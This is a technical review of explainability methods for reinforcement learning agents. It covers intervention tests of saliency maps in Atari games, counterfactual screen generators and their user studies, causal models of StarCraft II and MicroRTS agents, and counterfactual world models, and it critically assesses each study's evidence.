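| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Moving the player to a new position |

A fat-hand intervention is meant to change one factor but also changes others. For example, moving the player to another corridor also changes its distance from every enemy, so if the agent then acts differently, it could be responding to either change. This breaks Woodward's condition that an intervention should leave the outcome's other causes undisturbed. How an intervention is classified depends on the question as well as on the change. For example, reflecting the scene preserves the concept "there is a gap in the wall" but not "the gap is on the left".

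### What researchers inferred from saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 11 that cited saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents, with 46 such claims in total. All 46 relied on reading a bright area as something the agent was focusing on, and 40 also included an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

Two of those three tests changed the game. In Ms. Pac-Man, researchers suspected that an agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet beside the route. The agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of enemies upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them. In the third test, they suspected that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest had not learned to surface for air, so they ran more games and found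 that it died mostly from suffocation.

Many of the other claims would be hard to test at all. According to one, an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show this to be false. Atrey and colleagues therefore propose a fixed form for such claims:

{concept} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

An experimenter can then change the concept in the game state and check whether the salience changes as the claim implies.

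### Tunnels, scores and enemies

To do this, Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a collection of rewritten Atari games whose state an experimenter can set. They trained agents on two of the games and tested three hypotheses.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, which lets the ball bounce around behind the wall and hit many bricks. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, and researchers had taken this as evidence that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If an agent recognises tunnels in general, a tunnel elsewhere should be about as salient. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways by various distances. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, and reflecting the bricks,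 ball and paddle together. Neither change restored the original pattern.

This refutes the claim that the bright patch came from a general tunnel detector. The experiment recorded salience, not where the agent sent the ball, so it does not refute the claim that the agent aims at tunnels. The agent may aim only at tunnels in the places where it usually digs them.

The second hypothesis came from Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player. One possible reason was that the agent had memorised a route and used the score to tell how far along it was. Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways and recorded 50 samples of the first 1,000 steps of a game. For each kind of change, they compared the change in the agent's reward with the change in the score's salience on object maps:

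| What happened to the displayed score | Correlation between the two changes |
|---|---|
| Returned to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 |
| Jumped to a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 |
| Stayed at one number | 0.04 |
| Started at 3,000 and fell at every step | 0.12 |

All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early. But the score stayed about as salient as in a normal game, so its salience did not indicate how well the agent would play. Atrey and colleagues describe all but one of the correlations as insignificant, although their full results give p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The relationship is weak in any case, since even the strongest correlation accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation. Part of the relationship may come from how they handled early deaths, which was to freeze the reward and set the salience to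 zero for the rest of the 1,000 steps.

Changing the score changed the agent's play, which is direct evidence that the agent responded to the score, so the hypothesis still stands. The experiment refuted only the idea that the score's salience measures how much the agent's success depends on it.

The third hypothesis was that enemies become more salient as they approach because the agent has learned to identify and avoid nearby ones. Atrey and colleagues first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play. On object maps, the correlations between distance and salience were weak, positive for some of the five enemies and negative for others. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away. The resulting correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04, and none was significant.

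They report the same lack of correlation for the other types of map, but their detailed results for perturbation maps are less clear-cut. In ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when closer, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. When the experimenters set the distance themselves, only one enemy still had a significant correlation, of −0.13. Results from ordinary play and from intervention can differ in this way when something else, such as the stage of the game, affects both distance and salience. However, the experimenters had fewer measurements for the other four enemies and could have missed an effect of this size.

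Here too, the agent may well have learned to avoid enemies. Testing that would require moving an enemy and recording which way the agent turned. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but do not explain an agent's behaviour without further evidence.

### Measuring play instead of salience

Later work applied the same kind of intervention to the original games and measured how well agents played. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 variations on 16 games and argued that heat maps are not enough to detect agents that succeed for the wrong reasons. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues extended the collection to more than 224 variations in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). The games' source code is not public, so the researchers overwrite values in the console's memory while the game runs.

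The main example is Pong, a simple table tennis game. Heat maps for trained agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests a sensible strategy. But the computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. If an experimenter moved only the ball, the opponent's paddle would soon follow, and an agent that watched either one would appear to follow the ball. To find out which one the agent watches, the experimenter has to replace the equation for the opponent's paddle. In one variation, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. Agents that had relied on the opponent's position then played worse, even though the ball behaved as before.

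Blüml and colleagues looked for similar failures in 15 games. They changed each game in ways that should not make it harder, such as stopping all the cars in a game about crossing a road. About 130 people practised the original version of a game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. They scored higher on the changed version in 13 games and lower in two. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learned directly from pixels, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15.

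The human results make it unlikely that the new versions were simply harder. But they don't show that each agent had learned a particular shortcut, because an agent that has never seen a stationary car might fail just because the screen is unfamiliar. The Pong result is more informative because the experimenters changed one specific thing they suspected the agent was using.

### Drawing the screen that would change the action

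In all of these experiments, the analyst chooses a change and observes the result. In *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019) instead choose a different action and look for a screen that would have led to it. This screen, which they call a counterfactual state, differs as little as possible from the real one but would make the agent act differently. Wachter and colleagues proposed this kind of explanation for loan decisions. Here a trained generator keeps the new screen realistic, as in the work on image classifiers. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) describes the method more fully and adds a larger user study.

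They divide the agent's network into two parts. The first, A, turns the screen s into a list of 256 activations, z = A(s). The second, π, turns z into a probability for each action. Four further networks learn from 25 million steps of play, in which a fifth of the actions are random to add variety:

| Network | What it does | What its training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder E | Summarises the screen in 16 numbers | Keeping what the generator needs but hiding the action probabilities |
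| Discriminator D | Guesses the action probabilities from the 16 numbers | Accurate guesses |
| Generator G | Draws a screen from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities | Matching the original screen |
| Wasserstein autoencoder | Compresses z to 128 numbers and restores it | Accurate restoration and an orderly compressed space |

The generator's loss is the average of

‖G(E(s), π(z)) − s‖²

which is the squared difference between the redrawn screen and the original. With this loss alone, the encoder could put everything about the screen into its 16 numbers, and the generator would ignore the action probabilities. Changing the probabilities would then leave the picture the same. The discriminator prevents this. It learns by minimising ‖D(E(s)) − π(z)‖², while the encoder tries to defeat it by minimising

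−λ · H(D(E(s)))

H is entropy, which is highest when the discriminator gives every action the same probability. The weight λ controls how thoroughly the encoder removes information about the action. Raising λ takes the results from almost invisible changes to the screen to distorted pictures. If training succeeds, the 16 numbers describe whatever is irrelevant to the agent's choice, and the generator must get the rest from the action probabilities.

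It remains to find suitable probabilities. Giving the new action a probability of 1 could produce a strange picture, because the agent is rarely so certain. Changing z directly is also risky, since many lists of 256 numbers correspond to no screen at all. Olson and colleagues therefore search in the autoencoder's compressed space, where nearby points are more likely to represent states that the agent could be in. Starting from the point w₀ for the real screen, they look for a point w that minimises

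‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − p)

where p is the probability of the new action after the autoencoder has restored w to 256 activations. The first term keeps the change small and the second rewards a higher p. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the second term by about 2.2, so it is worthwhile only if it adds less than that to the squared distance. The generator then draws a screen from the new action probabilities and the original 16 numbers.

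In Q*bert, where a character hops around a pyramid to colour its squares, the method produced a screen on which the square to the upper right was already coloured, so the agent would hop to the upper left. Other screens had errors, such as one from Seaquest with two submarines, although the game only ever has one. Small objects such as bullets sometimes disappeared, because a few wrong pixels hardly affect the loss. To reduce this problem, Olson and colleagues made training ignore tiny errors in the background.

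The search finds internal activations for which the agent's last layer favours the new action, but the procedure never shows the finished screen to the agent to check that the screen would produce those activations.

### Could people spot the faulty agent?

Olson and colleagues first tested whether the screens looked real. Thirty people who were not experts in machine learning played Space Invaders for five minutes and then rated 30 pictures from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real screens scored 4.97 on average, counterfactual states 4.00, and pictures from a simplified version of the method 1.93. The difference of almost one point between real screens and counterfactual states was not statistically significant, but a study of 30 people can easily miss a real difference.

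The same people rated their understanding of the agent before and after seeing ten counterfactual states. The rating rose for 15 people, fell for eight and stayed the same for seven. This is weak evidence, since people may feel they understand an agent when they don't.

The 2021 study gave 60 people a task with a right answer. Olson and colleagues trained a second Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship, and chose two agents with almost equal scores. Participants watched a video of each agent and were told that one of them had a faulty sensor. They had to identify that agent and say whether it could not see the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Then they studied ten explanations for each agent, saw a chart of their answers about what each agent seemed to notice, and answered both questions again.

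Each explanation showed the original screen, a second screen that would lead to another action, and an image highlighting the differences. For half the participants, the second screen was an altered version made by the generator. For the others, it was a real screen from 25 million frames of play. Of the frames where the agent had acted differently, it was the most similar to the original, judged by the agent's activations.

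| Altered screens | Found the faulty agent before | Found the faulty agent after | Named the fault after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Real | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

Nobody in either group named the fault before seeing the explanations. Random guessing would get both the agent and the fault right one time in eight, so the group that saw real screens did little better than chance.

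The generated screens helped because the faulty agent's ship never moved in them. The agent couldn't see its ship, so the ship's position didn't affect its actions, and changing the action probabilities didn't lead the generator to move the ship. Real screens often differed from the original in many ways at once, possibly including the ship's position. Even a set of 25 million frames often contained none that was close enough.

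The study has some limits. Olson and colleagues doubled λ for the faulty agent to make the changes easier to see, which may partly explain why the two agents' pictures differed. The doubling does not explain why people named the right fault, since stronger changes should have made the ship more likely to move. The two groups also saw different alternative actions, because the researchers chose them by a different rule for each method. Participants who saw generated screens most often said they had relied mainly on the highlights, which suggests that what had changed mattered more to them than how real it looked.

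Atrey and colleagues' method requires a game whose state can be set, but every screen it produces is genuine and the analyst knows exactly what has changed. Olson and colleagues need only recorded play and access to the agent's activations, though their generator can draw things that the game would not. The 2021 study did not show participants any screens made by changing the game state, which could have been both genuine and close to the original.

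### Showing the new screens to the agent

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) added the missing check by giving generated screens back to five agents and counting how often each agent chose the intended action. It also introduced a simpler generator. The method sorts recorded screens into groups by the action the agent chose, and the generator learns to turn a screen from one group into a screen from another, much as a picture of a horse can be turned into a picture of a zebra. A second network judges whether each new screen looks real and which group it belongs to. To discourage unnecessary changes, training also penalizes differences between the original screen and the result of changing it and then changing it back.

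| Agent | Older method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, usual rewards | 28% | 59% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded only for power pills | 20% | 49% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded for staying alive | 20% | 46% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% | 70% |
| Space Invaders, blind to its ship | 17% | 53% |

The agents had five or six possible actions, so picking one at random would succeed about 20 or 17 per cent of the time. By this measure, the older method's screens hardly influenced the agents towards the intended actions. The last two agents in the table are the ones from the 2021 user study, so people could find the fault from pictures that mostly failed as counterfactuals. They needed to learn only which object never changed. The results have a limitation, because both methods draw a single screen while the agents need four. Huber and colleagues copied the screen four times, which makes everything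 appear motionless.

They also tested whether people could use the screens to work out an agent's strategy. Participants saw five typical situations for each of the three Ms. Pac-Man agents and tried to pick the object that mattered most to that agent. On average, they got 0.80 of the three answers right without counterfactual states, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with the new one. The new method's advantage may be slightly inflated, because Huber and colleagues excluded seven of the 30 people in that group but none of the 30 who saw no counterfactual states. This was partly because people could be excluded for not looking at the explanations, which only applied to those who were given them.

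Neither method helped people choose the best agent for scoring points or surviving. People who saw the older method's screens were less satisfied than those who saw none, and some participants complained about visual flaws. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example of such a flaw in a generated Ms. Pac-Man screen, where the agent supposedly turns left but Ms. Pac-Man is missing. The survey found that only five methods used counterfactual states, while saliency maps were still the most common way to explain actions.

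*SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) combines the two ideas by using a saliency map to guide the generator. Its loss penalises changes outside the salient areas, and the generator draws all four screens so that movement stays consistent. In a motorway simulation, it put a car in front of the agent's car to make the agent change lanes. Huber and colleagues' generator moved a car off the road with the same aim.

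The saliency map makes the changes smaller but also has the weakness that Atrey and colleagues found. If the map misses something the agent uses, the penalty discourages the generator from changing it, so the explanation will probably leave it out.

Samadi and colleagues also got a very different result for the oldest method. In their tests, its screens produced the intended action 71 to 100 per cent of the time, except in one driving task that it failed to learn. They used different agents and searched for good settings, which may explain part of the gap. They noticed that in Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man the method kept drawing the same scenes. A generator that has found one screen on which the agent always moves left can return it every time and score 100 per cent, but that screen is no help in understanding the situation in question. Samadi and colleagues' own method succeeded only 39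 to 57 per cent of the time in those two games, and they did not test it on people.

### States that the agent could have reached

A generated state can look realistic but be impossible under the rules. *RACCER* (2023) therefore searches for counterfactual states by playing on from the current state. It ranks states higher if they are only a few actions away, if the agent's own policy would probably reach them, and if reaching them doesn't depend on lucky random events. In a user study, people predicted an agent's behaviour better with these states than with those from Huber and colleagues' generator, with which they were right 70.94 per cent of the time.

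The most recent comparison went beyond games. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, August 2026) tested these methods on a simulation of New York's bicycle-sharing scheme. A self-adaptive system changes its behaviour as conditions change. In this one, an agent moved bicycles among five stations to prevent shortages. Instead of a screen, it observed 38 numbers describing things such as the weather and the bicycles at each station. The paper adapted Huber and colleagues' generator to such data and compared it with three versions of RACCER on 100 situations. The first version searches a tree of possible actions. The other two evolve sequences of actions, one for future actions and the other for alternatives to the agent's recent actions.

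| Method | Time per explanation | Share of numbers that changed | Plausible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Under 0.001 seconds | 69% | 82% |
| Tree search | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| Evolved future | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| Evolved past | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

The generator also needed about 14 hours of training first. All four methods found an explanation in 99 per cent of situations.

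A state counted as plausible if it obeyed three rules, such as that no station holds more bicycles than it has room for. The search methods necessarily passed because their states came from the simulator. The generator's figure means that nearly one in five of its explanations described an impossible situation. Software could easily filter those out, but only for rules that someone has written down. The task was also fairly easy because any different action counted. An action specifies two stations and the number of bicycles to move between them, so moving five bicycles instead of four would qualify. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped anyone.

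Speed would matter to a person waiting for an answer. The search methods also have to try different actions from the same point, so the researchers had to add a function that returns the simulation to any earlier state. Atrey and colleagues used rewritten games because they needed the same ability, which many real systems lack.

One way around it is to train a network to imitate the environment. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained such a network to run backwards. Given an action that the user would have preferred and the state it should lead to, the network draws the state that would normally have come before. They tested this on 70 people who watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee after something in its surroundings had changed. People identified the cause 64.9 per cent of the time with the drawings,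 compared with 26.5 per cent without them. The test suited the method because they had deliberately trained each agent in a single unchanging layout, so the drawings tended to show that layout and people could find the cause by looking for the difference. The method doesn't check that the agent would have chosen the preferred action in the drawn state.

Random events are also difficult for a learned imitation of a game. If the agent had jumped, the same obstacles should still appear afterwards. *Look Back* (2026) achieves this for Chrome's dinosaur game by inferring the noise from the observed screens and using it in a diffusion model to predict the new ones. So far, the method has been used to train better agents, not to explain existing ones.

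## Causal models of strategy games played by trained agents

In a strategy game, the reason for a move often lies several moves ahead. A player builds barracks to train soldiers and trains soldiers to attack, but the current screen does not show these purposes. Some researchers therefore write a functional causal model of the game, with variables such as the number of barracks, and use it to explain a trained agent's choices. The model's equations do not describe the agent's network, so it is unclear how much they can reveal about the network.

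### Actions as labels on arrows

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) introduced the action influence model, a functional causal model in which every arrow is associated with an action. Its main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, a real-time game in which players build bases and armies and fight each other. The agent could build a supply depot, build barracks, train a fighting unit or attack. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) lists the model's nine variables, which include the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks, army units, and destroyed enemy units and buildings.

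Each variable has a separate equation for every action that affects it. For example, army size depends on the numbers of supply depots S and barracks B only when the agent trains a unit:

army size = F(S, B), if the action is "train a unit"

A person who knows the game draws the arrows of the causal graph. Regression then fits the equations to recorded play, and each recorded step updates only the equations for the action taken. The variables with no outgoing arrows, here the destroyed units and buildings, represent the agent's rewards.

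To explain why the agent built a supply depot, a program follows the arrows in the causal model from that action to the rewards. More depots allow a larger army, which destroys more units and buildings. If the chain is long, the program reports only its beginning and end.

A "why not?" question compares two chains. Suppose the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 army units, and builds another depot. A user asks why it didn't build barracks. The program answers in four steps:

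1. Trace the chain for the real action, from depots through army size to the rewards.
2. Trace the chain for the alternative, from barracks through army size to the rewards.
3. Use the equations to find a state in which barracks would have been the right choice. In this case it has 3 depots and is otherwise the same.
4. Keep only what differs, which is 1 depot against 3, and put it into a ready-made sentence.

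The resulting answer is that a depot is more desirable because the agent needs more depots in order to destroy more units and buildings.

Step 3 does not predict what would have happened if the agent had built barracks, since that would have changed the number of barracks and not the number of depots. The formal definition calls for such a prediction, keeping the earlier variables at their current values and recalculating the later ones, but the published example does not follow it. The finished sentence also omits the numbers 1 and 3, the most specific part of the answer.

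### Did the explanations help people?

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people and split them equally into four groups. Participants watched five clips of the StarCraft II agent and, except in the group without explanations, could ask why it had or had not taken an action. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned none.

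| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal chains | 10.90 |
| Causal chains with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Participants given the simpler causal explanations did significantly better than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) or the list of variables (p = 0.034), but participants given the detailed version did not. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the group without explanations had learned very little from the clips. The best group got about 5.5 of the eight predictions right, and the group without explanations got about 4.2.

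The explanations had no significant effect on trust, which participants rated by how confident, predictable, reliable and safe the agent seemed. Madumal and colleagues suggested that participants might need more time with the agent to develop trust, or that the agent was not a trustworthy player.

### Good reasons and the agent's reasons

People can predict a competent player's next move if they understand the game, even without knowing how the player thinks. Madumal and colleagues acknowledged this problem in a follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their equations describe the game rather than the agent's policy, so they can show why an action is sensible but not what led the agent to take it.

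Suppose we replace the agent with one that chooses at random, and it happens to build a depot in the same state. If the equations don't change, the program gives the same explanation, even though the random agent had no reason for its choice. Explanations of untrained image classifiers and language models can fail in the same way.

The follow-up adds a decision tree that learns to imitate the agent's choices through a series of yes-or-no tests on the variables. In one state with 4 army units and 1 barracks, the tree's reasons for building a depot include both numbers. The causal graph then removes the barracks, because they are not on the chain from depots to rewards, and adds the goal. The system also predicts a later action that the current action makes possible, since people often mentioned such actions when they wrote their own explanations. In a study of 90 people, its explanations led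 to better results than two other kinds.

The tree depends on what the agent does, so the explanation reflects the agent more closely. But the tree can make the same choices as the network for different reasons, and it has only one leaf per action, which limits how complicated its rules can be.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) instead models the computation that produces the policy. One layer of its graph has a yes-or-no variable for each state and action pair, recording whether the policy chooses that action in that state. This does explain choices, but it suits a planner that calculates its policy from a known description of the task. With 1,000 states and four actions, that layer alone has 4,000 variables, and a strategy game has far more states.

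### Learning the arrows from recorded games

Drawing the graph by hand takes an expert, who may get it wrong. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) instead learned the graph from the agent's games, using conditional-independence tests, which check whether two quantities are still related once others are held fixed. Their graph for StarCraft II had no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, although workers earn money. The agent had rarely built more workers, so its games contained too little evidence of the effect. A missing arrow may therefore reflect how the agent plays rather than the rules of the game.

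Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, replaced both the expert's graph and the independence tests. They worked mainly with MicroRTS, a small strategy game for research, played on a grid of 16 by 16 squares. The trained agent controlled the blue units, and a program that had won a 2020 competition controlled the red ones. Labelling arrows with actions seemed uninformative to Zhang and colleagues in such a game, where an arrow from attacking units to the enemy base would merely restate what those units are for. Their variables are instead the numbers of each type of unit, such as blue Barracks or red Heavies (strong fighters that attack at close range). The method has four steps:

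1. Record all the counts whenever one of them changes.
2. For each ordered pair of variables, fit a model that predicts the next change in the target from the source and the other counts. The model is a set of Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which adds up the predictions of many small trees and gives a range of plausible answers.
3. Compare the predictions with the source at two values, holding the other counts x fixed. The effect is f(1, x) − f(0, x), where 0 is the source's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.
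4. Keep the arrow if the middle 95 per cent of these estimates excludes zero.

With n variables, the number of pairs grows as n², while the number of independence tests grows in the worst case as nᵏ⁺², where k is the largest number of neighbours any variable has. For 14 variables and k = 3, that is 182 ordered pairs compared with about 538,000 tests. On four benchmarks, the new method took at most 0.5 seconds, while two established algorithms took between 0.8 and 23 seconds. The saving matters little for 14 variables, and Zhang and colleagues say hundreds of variables would still be difficult.

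The fitted models also give a local graph for a single moment. In one game, blue was building Barracks while red was producing a Heavy. The local graph had a positive arrow from blue Barracks to blue Ranged units, which shoot from a distance, and a negative one from blue Ranged units to red Heavies. Blue went on to produce a Ranged unit that destroyed a red Heavy. When the researchers made blue produce a Heavy instead, as another arrow suggested, that unit also destroyed a red Heavy. Each is a single outcome, and red might have lost the unit anyway.

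The choice of a 95 per cent interval also affects the graph. If no count affected any other and each interval wrongly excluded zero 5 per cent of the time, the 182 pairs would still produce about nine false arrows. A stricter threshold removes true arrows as well as false ones. Moving from 90 to 95 per cent deleted the arrows from blue Base to blue Workers and from red Barracks to red Heavies, yet under the rules only a Base can produce Workers and only Barracks can produce Heavies. At 99 per cent, the graph also lost the arrows between blue Heavies and blue Ranged units, which Zhang and colleagues had interpreted as a trade-off in the agent's strategy.

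### Predicting what the agent will do

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the graphs were faithful to the agent by using them to predict its actions. For this test, the variables included the action itself. They made a prediction from each variable with an arrow to the action, and gave more weight to predictions from variables with stronger arrows.

| Task | Variables | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
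|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel (two-player Pong) | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

CausalXRL did best on three of the four tasks, but the causal graph may not be the reason. CausalXRL combines many trees, while the models it was compared with were a linear model and a single tree. A fairer comparison would be with BART given every variable and no graph. The test also excluded situations in which no arrow in the graph led to the action, where the graph could not have made a prediction.

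Accurate predictions on recorded games do not show that a model is causally faithful to the agent, because nobody intervened on those games. In ordinary Pong, for example, the positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle are correlated, so a model that uses the position of the ball could predict the moves of an agent that actually relies on the position of the paddle.

Eight experienced strategy-game players then tried CausalXRL. In a prediction exercise, all eight answers were correct when participants had local graphs, compared with four of eight when they had earlier game states and a standard measure of each variable's importance. Every participant worked under both conditions, on different questions. The result is encouraging, but the study was small, and Zhang and colleagues present it as exploratory. One question asked which blue unit would be affected first if red built more Heavies,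 and participants could largely read the answer off the graph's arrows.

The players rated their trust in the local graphs at 4.0 to 4.75 out of 5 on three measures. They did not rate their trust in the alternative, so these scores do not contradict the earlier finding that causal explanations had no significant effect on trust.

### What the arrows describe

An arrow in a CausalXRL graph can reflect the rules of the game, the agent's policy and the opponent's behaviour. Barracks lead to more Ranged units partly because the rules allow it and partly because the agent chooses to train them. If a different agent trained only Heavies, that arrow would disappear under the same rules. The graph therefore depends on the agent more than the StarCraft II equations do, since those take the action as given. But an arrow between two kinds of red unit may describe only the opponent. Two blue networks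 that always made the same choices would also produce the same graph, even if their internal computations differed. Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as stand-ins for the policy's behaviour, not as accounts of its neural computation.

Even as a description of behaviour, the graph relies on conditional ignorability, the assumption that nothing else affects both the source and the target once the model holds the recorded variables fixed. Zhang and colleagues justify this by saying that their variables include everything relevant, but unit counts omit where the units are and how much damage they have taken.

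Suppose that the agent has two Ranged units whenever red Heavies approach its base and none otherwise. Each time, its Workers destroy one Heavy and the Ranged units never fire. In the data, red loses one Heavy when the agent has two Ranged units and loses none when it has no Ranged units. A regression on unit counts would therefore estimate that each Ranged unit destroys half a Heavy, because it omits the Heavies' distance from the base. Data from more games would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct the estimate.

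When the method predicts the change in red Heavies, it leaves out the current number of red Heavies, even though that count is available and may affect both what blue builds and how many Heavies can die. Zhang and colleagues do include the time elapsed, which prevents the model from linking two counts merely because both change late in the game.

In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) added a small random shift to each action of a trained agent before the environment carried it out. Because the shifts were random, no hidden variable could have caused both a shift and the result, so they did not have to assume this. They then searched for a single summary Z of the states and actions that best explained changes in the total reward Y, and required this two-variable model to respond to interventions approximately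 as the full system did. They applied the method to swinging a pendulum and to robot table tennis. It shows which features of play lead to success or failure, but not why the network plays that way. The shifts also suit actions that vary by degree, such as the force on a joint, better than discrete choices, such as whether to build a depot or a barracks.

### A comparison with random numbers

A survey from December 2025 seems to offer stronger evidence for explanations based on a model of the environment. In it, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, report that such explanations varied 82 per cent less between similar states than the alternative. They trained a network f to predict the next state from the current state s and action a, and scored the importance of each variable as

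Iᵢ = E[|∂f(s, a)/∂sᵢ|]

This is the average sensitivity of the predicted next state to a small change in variable i. The alternative, random attribution, had a variance of 0.076 on CartPole and 0.074 on LunarLander, compared with 0.003 and 0.023 for the causal method. The causal method's variance was 96 per cent lower on CartPole and 68 per cent lower on LunarLander, an average reduction of 82 per cent.

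The results of almost any systematic method would vary less than random numbers. A method that always named the same variable would have zero variance, and so a reduction of 100 per cent, whether or not that variable mattered. The survey also describes the random method as giving every variable uniform importance. Equal scores would have zero variance, but the reported variances are close to 0.083, the variance of numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

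The formula also leaves out the policy. In CartPole, it gives the pole's angle the highest score, which reflects how pole balancing works rather than how the agent chooses its actions. A skilled agent and an unskilled one would receive the same scores if they visited the same states and took the same actions, even if one of them ignored the angle.

### Keeping the luck of one game

All these models average over many games, but people often ask about a single game. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, contrast the question "Will braking hard avoid an accident?" with "Was it the hard braking that prevented the accident?" The answer to the second question depends on the conditions of that drive. In a game, these conditions include every random event, so a counterfactual has to replay the game with the same random events and a different action.

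A world model is a network that learns to predict what an environment will do next. An ordinary one imagines new luck each time. The counterfactual world models in *Look Back* also receive what really happened and predict what would have happened instead. In the equation

next state = f(state, action, u)

the noise u stays the same while the action changes.

In one experiment, several agents each tried to match their own target number, and all shared a penalty equal to the sum of their squared errors. Suppose one agent's target is 3, it chooses 5, and the total penalty is 30. Its own error accounts for (3 − 5)² = 4, so the others contributed 26. If it had chosen 3, the penalty would have been 26. An ordinary world model has to estimate what the others will do. If they usually contribute 40, it predicts a penalty of 40 for choosing 3, which makes the better choice look worse than the agent's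 actual choice of 5.

There are two ways to train a counterfactual world model. If a simulator can repeat its random events, it can produce pairs of outcomes that share the same noise but follow different actions, and the network learns to predict one outcome from the other. If only ordinary recordings exist, a diffusion model learns to predict the next screen from random noise. Running it backwards on a real screen recovers the noise that would have produced that screen, and running it forwards from that noise with another action gives the counterfactual.

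For Chrome's dinosaur game, where a dinosaur jumps over cacti and ducks under birds, the recovered noise preserved the obstacles much better than fresh noise did:

| Measure (lower is better) | Counterfactual model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the screen when the action stays the same | 0.37 | 1.89 |
| Change in the obstacles when the action differs | 2.34 | 9.57 |
| Distance from real screens (FID) | 15.94 | 37.72 |

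A recording of a game does not reveal every chance outcome. If a player declines a gamble, for example, the recording does not show whether it would have paid off, so the best answer to that counterfactual question is a probability.

The same recordings can support different counterfactuals. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an attack succeeds, and the agent attacks on the left and wins. In one causal model, heads means success on either side. In another, heads means success on the left and tails means success on the right. Both models give each attack a 50 per cent chance, so ordinary games cannot distinguish them. But an attack on the right would have won in the first model and lost in the second. *Look Back* proves that this ambiguity does not bias the training of agents, which depends on averages over many games. However, the ambiguity can reverse the answer when we explain a single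 game.

Strategy games add two difficulties. First, an opponent reacts to the agent, so the analyst cannot hold the opponent's recorded moves fixed when changing what the agent builds. The analyst has to keep the opponent's decision rule and random draws, and let its moves change. Second, the method assumes that the noise at each step is independent of earlier noise, and *Look Back* leaves persistent hidden variables to future work. In StarCraft II, where players see only part of the map, an enemy army can be such a variable, staying out of sight for many steps and affecting all of them.

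## Editing the internal goals and plans of maze and Sokoban agents

To find out how a particular network chooses its moves, an analyst has to intervene on the network's own equations. Researchers have done this in detail with an agent that runs through mazes towards a piece of cheese and with agents that push boxes onto targets in the game Sokoban. In both cases, they first looked for activations that seemed to represent a goal or a plan, then changed them and recorded what the agent did.

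### Channels that track the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a convolutional network with 3.5 million weights. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. In later tests the cheese could be anywhere, and the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and went to the top right. In 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top right split at some point, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. A regression on three distances, including the number of steps from the split to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82.4 per cent accuracy.

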